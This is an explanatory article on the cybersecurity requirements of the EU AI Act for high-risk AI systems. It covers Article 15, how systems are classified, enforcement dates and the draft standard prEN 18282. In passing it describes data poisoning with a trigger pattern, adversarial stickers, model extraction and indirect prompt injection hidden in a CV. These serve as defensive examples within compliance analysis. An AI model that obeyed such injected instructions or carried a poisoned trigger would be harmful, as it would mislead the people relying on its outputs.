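# Cybersecurity obligations for high-risk AI systems and their overlap with other regulation

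## What counts as a high-risk AI system, and what does security mean for one?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, imposes transparency duties on some others, and leaves most AI unregulated. For security, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance.

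Many high-risk AI systems also fall under other EU laws, on product safety, network security, finance, data protection or vehicles, so several sets of rules can apply to a single attack. How those rules overlap depends first on whether the system is high-risk and on what "security" means for software that learned its behaviour from data. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition that decides many borderline cases and postponed the high-risk rules.

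### The two routes into the high-risk class

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is under Article 6(1), which covers AI in products that the EU already regulates under the product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and aircraft. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) break the test into two conditions, both of which must be met. The system must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists an AI application in robot-assisted surgery as one example.

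The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products covered by Section B, such as vehicles, they apply only through the sector's own law.

The other route, Article 6(2), covers AI systems that need not involve a physical product. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which count as high-risk because of what they can do to people's lives. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Credit scoring is a typical case. When a scoring model goes wrong, a person can lose the chance of a loan, even though nobody is physically hurt. An attacker who can shift the scores can decide who gets a loan.

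Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area can stay out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider decides this itself, but must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database.

### What makes something a safety component

The definition of "safety component" matters because a regulated product may contain dozens of AI features, most of which have little to do with safety. Under Article 3(14), as amended in 2026, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, which now means that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

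The first limb depends on the provider's intention, and the evidence for it is what the provider has written in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The second depends on consequences, and the evidence is the system's design and the ways it can fail.

In automatic emergency braking, for example, an AI system detects a pedestrian ahead and applies the brakes. Its purpose is to prevent injury, so it clearly meets the first limb. It also meets the second, because braking hard on an empty motorway or failing to brake at a crossing puts people in danger.

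A feature that learns the driver's preferred cabin temperature meets neither limb, because its purpose is comfort and its failure would only make the driver uncomfortable. The European Commission reaches the same conclusion about a smart thermostat whose failure would cause only discomfort or a higher energy bill. The amendment added Article 6(1a) for such cases, under which AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component.

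Labelling a feature as "comfort" does not settle how it is classified, however. If the same feature also adjusted the seat while the car was moving, a malfunction could push the driver away from the pedals, and the second limb would cover it. Article 6(1b) makes this explicit because it brings back into scope any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's vehicle example is lane assistance, which a manufacturer may present as a way to make driving more pleasant, but which can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. A program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is also covered if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility.

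Even a security tool can qualify as a high-risk AI system. Under the Commission's interpretation, an AI component meant for cybersecurity may be a safety component of a product if its failure would endanger people or property.

In the amended text, the definition in Article 3(14) mentions danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A convenience feature whose failure could damage a kitchen but not injure anyone therefore seems to fit both the definition and the exclusion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) do not resolve this overlap, because the Commission published them for consultation in May 2026, before the amendment became law. The guidelines are also not binding, and their general part acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

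### Who owes the duties, and how they show compliance

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. If a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider is responsible for building a system that meets Article 15.

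A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider carries it out alone or brings in a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments.

The Act requires "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity but contains no technical specification of what that means for a particular system. Harmonised standards should fill that gap. These are European technical standards, written at the European Commission's request, that set out a legal requirement in enough detail to build and test against. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that their system complies with the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary,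 but a provider who doesn't must demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

Under the product route, some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards throughout. The European Commission considers that a system remains high-risk even if the manufacturer uses this option; otherwise manufacturers could avoid the classification by applying the standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a high-risk classification does not by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside body where the product law leaves a choice. The amendment also disregards, for classification, outside checks that a product needs for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

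### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 groups three properties together: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A stop sign is enough to separate them.

A car's camera system recognises a clean stop sign on a clear day nearly every time. This is accuracy, meaning how well the system does its job under the conditions its makers planned for. If wet snow covers half the sign, the system reads it as a speed limit and the car drives through the junction. This is a failure of robustness, the ability to cope with faults, errors and unusual conditions. If someone puts a sticker on the sign designed to make the system see a speed limit, the car also drives through, but this is a failure of cybersecurity because someone caused the error deliberately.

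*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as protection against unintentional causes and cybersecurity as protection against intentional ones. A sticker that makes a car misread a road sign could therefore be either a robustness or a cybersecurity problem. If a music fan put it there to advertise a band, with no thought of passing cars, nobody would have attempted to alter the system's output, and the misreading would be a robustness problem.

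Engineers often measure these properties by comparing scores. Suppose the sign reader correctly reads 98 of 100 clean signs, 90 of 100 snowy ones, and 30 of 100 with hostile stickers. Its accuracy on clean signs is 98%. The 8-point drop measures its robustness to snow, and the 68-point drop measures its vulnerability to those particular stickers. A good score in snow is weak evidence that the model will resist stickers, because attackers deliberately target its weak points. They can also adapt once the provider adds a defence.

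Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental faults and deliberate manipulation, and call the latter "adversarial robustness". A technical paper with "robustness" in its title may therefore deal with what the AI Act treats as cybersecurity. EU laws also differ in what they treat as a cybersecurity matter. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a certification system for digital products, counts both accidental and deliberate events as cyber threats. Nolte and colleagues expect this mismatch to create ambiguity, since a certificate under the 2019 law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act.

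### The attacks that the Act names

The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the legal text, lists attacks in order of the stage they target, from a model's training data to its use.

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the training data. For instance, an attacker could add photographs of stop signs that have a small yellow square on them and are labelled as speed limits, so that the trained model misreads any sign with a yellow square. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts a pre-trained component that the developer then builds on. Nolte and colleagues use the term more broadly, for manipulation of the trained model itself. Adversarial examples, which the Act also calls "model evasion", are inputs designed to make a trained model err, such as a road sign with a sticker on it. Confidentiality attacks extract information about the model or its training data.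 In a credit-scoring system, that data could include the records of real borrowers.

The last item, "model flaws", is harder to define. Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart for the term in machine-learning research. They propose reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. The term might instead mean coding errors, but the other attacks on the list work against models that have none.

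Ordinary cyberattacks, such as stealing a password, exploiting an unpatched server, or intercepting network traffic, could also be used against a payroll program. To distinguish ordinary weaknesses from AI-specific ones, Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with rules written by hand, and checking whether the weakness disappears. An unpatched server would still be unpatched, so that weakness is ordinary. Data poisoning would become impossible because hand-written rules have no training data, so that weakness is specific to AI.

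Someone who uses an adversarial example may never access the computer. A sticker on a public road reaches the model through the camera, so access logs won't record the attack. There may also be no faulty code to repair, because the model's response results from its training.

An attacker can also use an ordinary break-in to carry out an AI-specific attack, for example by getting into a training server with a stolen password and altering the data. This is one reason recital 76, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for providers to take into account the underlying computer infrastructure as well as the model (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

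### When the duties start

As of December 2026, no provider has to meet Article 15 yet. The requirements for high-risk systems apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months.

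The main official reason is that the standards, national authorities and guidelines needed to support the rules were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Member states were also slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The Commission's classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft in May. More than 110 companies based in the EU were also among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines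 after delays*.

Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system first sold or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption has no general end date, and the European Union clarified in 2026 that it applies by type and model. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling units of the same model in 2029 or 2032 without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment.

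Attack methods improve every year, and a serious defence against a new one may require retraining or redesigning the model. If that counts as a significant change, the provider of an exempt system has a reason to delay it, because the change would end the exemption.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the large-scale EU databases listed in Annex X of the Act.

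## What does Article 15 of the AI Act require?

Article 15 has five paragraphs and takes up about a page. The European Union's 2026 amendment changed parts of the surrounding articles but not Article 15. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of Articles 9 to 15, divides it into eight requirements: six on how the system works and behaves, one on process and one on documentation. Of those seven articles, Article 15 covers the widest range of AI-specific risks.

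Article 15 mostly describes the properties a high-risk system must have, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for ensuring that the system has them. In the credit-scoring example, the provider is the software company, not the bank.

### An appropriate level, kept up over time

Article 15(1) requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 8, that level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which roughly means what competent people in the field currently know how to do. Security that is adequate for ranking loan applications may be far too weak for guiding a surgical robot, and measures that are adequate in 2028 may be out of date by 2031.

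The system must also perform consistently in all three respects throughout its lifecycle. Suppose the scoring model identifies 80 of every 100 borrowers who will default, but two years later, after a recession, it identifies only 60. Nobody attacked it and the software is the same, but the borrowers have changed, which engineers call drift. Security can also decline while the software stays the same, because a newly published attack can easily fool a model that withstood every attack known at its launch. Paragraph 1 is a rule about design and development, and a provider can't design against an attack that nobody has invented. Consistent performance therefore depends in large part on the duties to monitor and correct a system after sale.

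Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It does not mention cybersecurity, though the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" may cover it. The paragraph therefore gives providers little assurance that there will be an official measure of security.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default. A model that predicts everyone will repay is 95% accurate but useless to the bank, because it identifies none of the 50. The bank needs to know what share of defaulters the model identifies and how many borrowers it would wrongly reject.

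Article 13 goes further than Article 15(3) by also requiring the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, and any known circumstances that could lower them. Disclosing these weaknesses helps the bank, but it also helps anyone who wants to cheat the system, and Article 13 has no rule for resolving that conflict.

### Faults, backups and feedback loops

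Paragraph 4 covers problems that arise without an attacker. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, either within the system or in its environment. In the scoring system, these might include an empty field, an income in the wrong currency, or a credit bureau's server that stops responding.

Redundancy is one permitted method. The provider could run a simple rule-based score alongside the model and send an application to a human whenever the two differ widely. A fail-safe plan might be to stop scoring when the credit bureau's data is missing. Stopping is harmless for a loan but may be dangerous for a moving machine. Redundancy protects less against attackers than against accidents. Two copies of a model on separate servers rarely suffer the same disk failure, but an input that fools one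 copy will fool the other.

The last part of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, and to deal with any that remain. Suppose the model at first scores people from one district too low, and the bank rejects nearly all of them. The bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so the next batch of training data contains hardly any borrowers from that district, and the model keeps making the same mistake. One remedy would be to lend to a small random sample of the people the model would reject and train the model on the results.

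The wording does not make clear whether a system "continues to learn" if the provider retrains it by hand every quarter and ships the result as an update, although the bias can build up in the same way.

### The security duty

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk AI systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the systems' vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so they can differ between products. For weaknesses specific to AI, the solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

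For data poisoning, those five verbs could mean that the software company limits who can add loan records to the training set and compares each new batch with earlier ones. If a batch looks wrong, the company would halt the retraining and restore the last clean version of the model. It would also cap how far any single batch can move the scores, to limit the damage from an undetected attack.

The phrase "where appropriate" in paragraph 5 lets a provider omit a measure that makes no sense for its system. For example, a model that is never retrained does not need checks on new batches of training data, although its original training data still needs protection. Paragraph 5 does not explicitly require the provider to record why it omitted a measure, but without a record the provider would struggle to defend the omission later.

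### Testing, records and logs

The rest of the Act's high-risk chapter sets out how to put these requirements into practice. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's lifecycle. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, including under foreseeable misuse, and review them as systems in use produce new evidence. It must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but Article 9 sets no test for that.

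Article 9 usefully requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. The software company might decide that no more than 2% of a fixed set of manipulated applications may flip from rejection to approval. If 5% flip, it has failed its own test, and it can't claim afterwards that the limit was 6%. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 with methods for such testing. For reliability, these include stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, monitoring for drift, and deliberately injected faults. For attacks, the main method is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

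The provider must also consider how the requirements affect one another. Training a model to withstand hostile inputs can make it slightly less accurate on ordinary ones, so a provider that improves security this way may have to declare a lower accuracy.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation showing that the system complies. The provider must keep this documentation up to date, and authorities can ask for it for ten years after the system goes on sale. Small and medium-sized enterprises can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business definition.

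Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let the deployer oversee the system. The article sets a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification. A scoring system could therefore log every score but not the application behind it, and an investigator could not reconstruct how someone had fooled the model. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. If someone poisons training data slowly over a year, the earliest logs may be deleted before the attack ends.

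Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures for design, testing, data handling and changes to the AI system, and named responsibilities for managers and staff. A small provider may do this on a smaller scale but must still meet the level of protection that the Act requires.

Companies that already run similar procedures under product law can include the AI checks in them, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. The Commission may also limit how Article 15 applies to a product covered by Section A of Annex I if the product's own law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Its detailed rules on these limits are due by 2 August 2027.

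### Suppliers

Few providers build every part of their AI systems themselves. The software company might license a language model to read applicants' documents, rent a cloud service for training, and buy a data-cleaning tool. If the language model's supplier won't reveal how it tested the model for poisoning, the company can't assess that risk properly.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and each supplier of a system, model, tool, service, component or process that goes into the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, may publish voluntary model terms.

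Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the written agreement requirement, which is understandable because a volunteer who publishes a code library can't sign contracts with everyone who downloads it. This leaves the provider to check the library alone. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. A company that downloads one under an open licence therefore seems to need a written agreement with the developer, with whom it may have had no contact. It is unclear whether the licence itself could count as that agreement.

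Responsibility can also pass to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, because they become its provider. If the bank adapts a general office assistant to score loan applicants, it must meet the requirements of Article 15. Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, then requires the original provider to give the new one, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be made into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and few companies are likely to leave it out.

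### The bank's part, and monitoring after sale

Article 15 does not directly require the bank, as deployer, to secure the system. The bank's main duty, under Article 26, is to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the instructions restrict access to the training data to two trained employees, the bank has to comply. If they don't mention access, the AI Act gives the bank much less guidance on it, although other security laws may cover it.

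The bank must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how the system works, and make sure any input data the bank controls is relevant and representative. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law.

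Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which is how it would learn that a new attack had made earlier tests obsolete. If the provider has reason to consider that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Union replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties of providers of Annex III systems begin.

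### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99, which sets the fines, does not list Article 15 separately, but it covers breaches of Article 16, which requires providers to comply with Article 15. The maximum is €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million.

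The same ceilings apply to deployers. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text also contains a new entry for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), so a company can now be fined for failing to cooperate with a new provider or for not having the supplier agreement. Giving false or misleading information to an authority carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

### Terms that the Act leaves undefined

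Article 3 defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, but it doesn't define robustness, cybersecurity, resilience or lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues treat robustness as resilience against accidental disruptions to performance, and cybersecurity as resilience against deliberate ones.

Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient" to attacks. Read literally, the second requirement could be stricter, because it lacks the qualifier "as possible", and a single successful attack would then prove a breach. It could also be weaker, because a system can be resilient without being as resilient as possible. The strict reading is hard to sustain, because no known method makes a large model immune to adversarial examples, and both paragraph 1 and the rest of paragraph 5 use the word "appropriate".

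Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Yet many of the best defences against poisoning are organisational, such as having two people approve every change to the training data. Recital 76, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls more broadly for "suitable measures, such as security controls". Article 17 also requires organisational procedures, so the omission in paragraph 5 probably matters less in practice than the wording suggests.

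The mismatch with machine-learning vocabulary can make a supplier's test report easy to misread. In a research paper, "robust accuracy of 71%" usually means that the model gave the right answer for 71% of inputs under a particular kind of attack. Under Nolte and colleagues' reading of the Act, that figure is evidence about cybersecurity but little evidence of how the system handles empty fields or wrong currencies. Such tests also usually measure the model by itself, whereas Article 15 applies to the whole system. The rest of the system may compensate for a model that hostile inputs often fool, for example by sending suspicious applications to a human, or expose a well-defended model, for example by running it on a server with a default password.

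Later legal writing does not always use "robustness" in the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites Nolte and colleagues for the legal analysis of Article 15, but describes robustness as a system's ability to work as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around its safeguards. This description is close to the machine-learning meaning, and it includes users, whom paragraph 5 does not mention.

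### An attacker with a valid login

Suppose a loan officer at the bank discovers by trial and error that choosing a different job title and rounding up the income adds 40 points to an applicant's score, and starts doing this for friends. The officer is deliberately altering the system's outputs by exploiting a weakness, which is most of what paragraph 5 describes. It is less clear whether an employee with a valid login is an "unauthorised third party", as a stranger who had stolen the officer's password clearly would be.

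On a narrow reading, the officer is not an unauthorised third party, because the officer works for the deployer and the bank granted the access. If robustness in paragraph 4 covers only unintentional causes, then neither paragraph would cover the fraud. The definition in *Regulating AI Agents* would close this gap, but paragraph 4's phrase "errors, faults or inconsistencies" doesn't describe deliberate fraud well.

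Two better arguments support bringing the officer under paragraph 5. The first is that Article 25(1) refers to any "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party". The word "other" implies that a deployer is itself a third party in relation to the original provider, and the same could be true of the deployer's staff. But Article 25 is about who becomes a provider, so its wording is only suggestive here.

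The other argument seems stronger. Paragraph 5 expressly covers adversarial examples, which often come from people who are allowed to supply an input. For example, a job applicant who was invited to send a CV might hide unauthorised instructions in it for the AI model that screens it. If permission to use a system took someone outside paragraph 5, the paragraph would not cover many of the attacks it names. It makes more sense to ask whether the person had permission to alter the outputs in that way, and the loan officer did not.

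Even this reading does not cover an engineer at the software company who poisons the training data, because the engineer is not a third party to the provider in any normal sense. Yet the engineer may do more damage than the loan officer could. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, on the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, repeats the phrase "unauthorised third parties" without explaining it.

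Even on the narrow reading, a provider would be unwise to ignore insiders. The officer's trick is misuse that a lender could foresee, so Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate it. The drafting is untidy, because one clause ties protective measures to risks from normal use, while a later one covers all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated. Article 17's requirements on data procedures and staff responsibilities cover the engineer's access. The bank, which has to monitor the system, is in the best position to notice that one officer's applicants do unusually well. The narrow reading would therefore more often change which article the provider had breached than whether it had breached one. Providers will have to wait for a definite answer from a court, or for the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 that the Commission must write under Article 96, which would not bind a court.

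### Is the wording too open?

The main argument for open-ended wording is that attacks change faster than laws. A statute that prescribed particular defences would soon oblige companies to install outdated ones, and might not require them to do more. Paragraph 5 names several kinds of attack but defines the general duty by an attack's effect, so a technique unknown in 2024 is covered without an amendment. The wording also has to fit very different products. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines the robustness rules, considers general language consistent with a law meant to apply across all sectors, but concludes that it needs accompanying detailed standards.

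A provider can't tell from Article 15 when it has done enough. Suppose the software company tries 1,000 manipulated applications and 20 get through. It could spend another six months reducing that number to 10, and another year reducing it to five. Article 9 requires it to choose a threshold in advance but doesn't specify one. A careful company may overspend or stay out of the market, while a careless one picks a threshold it knows it can meet. After a successful attack, the missing defence will also look much more obvious than it did beforehand.

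*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2025) proposes interpreting the Act's risk-based rules in terms of reasonableness and residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions. Under this reading, the company would not have to stop all 1,000 applications, but it would have to show why it was reasonable to leave the last 20. This fits Article 9, which accepts that some risk will remain. Requiring a good justification is better than requiring companies to meet an unknown number, though two national authorities could still disagree about the same justification.

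The objection is most serious while the technical standards are unfinished. The underlying problem is the lack of agreed tests, which a more specific Article 15 would not have solved, since legislators would have needed those tests to write it. Until the tests exist, a provider's best protection is a record of what it tested, what it found and why it stopped testing. Article 99 requires authorities setting a fine to consider the measures the company took and whether it was negligent, so a good record can reduce the fine even if the authority decides that the system was not secure enough.

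## How can a provider show that a system is secure enough?

Following a harmonised standard on AI security would be the most convenient way to show that a system meets Article 15(5), but there isn't one yet. The closest thing is a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually known as prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that write the AI Act's standards at the Commission's request, released it for comment in May 2026.

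Anyone can read the draft's introduction, scope, table of contents and most of its definitions for free. Clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements, are only in the full text, which the German standards institute sells from €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The free part shows which steps a provider must take and in what order, but not how well it must take them.

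### From circumstances to documentation

Clause 5 sets up a framework that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures. The provider then works through the remaining clauses roughly in order. The examples below apply them to the credit-scoring system that a software company sells to a bank.

Under clause 6, the provider describes the system's circumstances and its assets. One relevant circumstance might be that the bank's loan officers can request as many scores as they like. Assets are things an attacker might want to steal or change, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the loan records in its training data. Annex D lists AI-specific assets and is "normative", meaning it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard.

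Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities. For example, the scoring system's score might depend heavily on the applicant's job title, which nobody checks. Clause 8 covers threats, meaning who or what could exploit a vulnerability. A loan officer might exploit this one to help friends, or a broker who submits hundreds of applications might do so to earn commission.

Under clause 9, the provider decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and its probability. Suppose the company expects brokers to get 50 bad loans a year past the model, losing an average of €8,000 on each. The expected loss is €400,000 a year, which would justify a fairly expensive defence.

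That calculation leaves out harm to people outside the bank. The draft takes this definition from the Cyber Resilience Act, and a note to the definition refers to harm to an organisation. If an attacker made the model reject honest applicants from one town, those applicants would miss out on a loan, even though the bank might lose very little. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to consider risks to fundamental rights, so a calculation in euros alone would not be enough. The draft's introduction does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and clause 9 links the acceptance of security risks to the provider's wider risk management.

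Clause 10 is about choosing and implementing measures, and clause 11 is about testing them. The headings of clause 11 cover tests for poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm, as well as red teaming and the points in the lifecycle that trigger new tests. For adversarial examples, the provider must identify the relevant attacks and decide what to assume the attacker knows, because an attack is much harder for a broker who sees only scores than for someone with a copy of the model.

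Finally, clause 12 requires documentation of each earlier step and of the instructions for use. This should let an assessor trace a weakness from the list of vulnerabilities to a threat, a measure and a test result. If the list includes the unchecked job title but no test covers it, the assessor can easily see that the test is missing.

### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 has a heading for each class of attack named in Article 15(5): data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each heading has five subheadings, which repeat the Article's verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

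The five measures could apply to the loan officer's trick with job titles as follows. To prevent it, the company checks job titles against payslips before the model uses them. To detect it, the system flags applications that an officer submits several times with small changes. To respond, the company sends flagged applications to a second person. To resolve the problem, it retrains the model to give unchecked fields less weight. As a control, it limits how many points any unchecked field can add, so an unnoticed trick does less damage.

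Some cells are harder to fill, such as "resolve" for confidentiality attacks. These attacks include model extraction, in which the attacker copies a model, often by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The company can limit the number of queries and watch for unusual patterns, but it can't take back a model that somebody has already copied. "Resolve" can then only mean fixing the vulnerability and perhaps replacing the model.

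The grid is useful mainly because it shows what a provider has left out. A provider that has spent its whole budget on prevention will have to explain four empty columns.

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry that reproduces more of the definitions, shows that the draft would also settle some of the Act's vague terms. "Model flaws", for which Nolte and colleagues found no established meaning, would cover weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. This takes in coding errors as well as weaknesses peculiar to machine learning. Data poisoning would include tampering with data that a system looks up while in use, such as a file of lending rules that a language model consults, although the Act mentions only training data.

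Language models fit the grid less well. The draft defines prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that make it act against its intended use. In the indirect kind, the attacker hides the instructions in a document or web page that the model processes later, as in the CV with instructions for the screening model. Threats to generative AI have their own heading outside the grid, without the five subheadings. In the edition listed in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the part under this heading begins on the same page as clause 11, so it is less than a page long, which seems short for some of the most common attacks on current systems.

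### Where the standard stands

As of early December 2026, prEN 18282 is still a draft, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, ran until 15 July 2026 in Germany, and its result does not appear to be public. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July 2026, lists the standard as under development. iTeh Standards gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

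According to iTeh Standards, the draft was due to be submitted to the enquiry by 27 August 2025 but was not submitted until 7 May 2026.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some AI standards could skip the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, comments from the enquiry are held over until the next version. If a national body pointed out during the enquiry that a test was too easy to pass, the test could still appear unchanged in the first published standard. In late 2026, CEN will start phasing in direct publication as the normal route for its standards generally. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a formal vote will be necessary only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry.

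A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews the substance of the standard and has it cited if it finds that the text accurately reflects the law.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a broader set. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

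If prEN 18282 came out on 12 January 2027 and also took three months to be cited, the citation would come in mid-April, about seven and a half months before the duties of Annex III providers begin on 2 December 2027. That may be enough time to reorganise their paperwork, but it is little time to redesign a model that fails the tests. In the meantime, providers can follow EN 18286 to show that their quality management is in order, but not that their systems resist attack.

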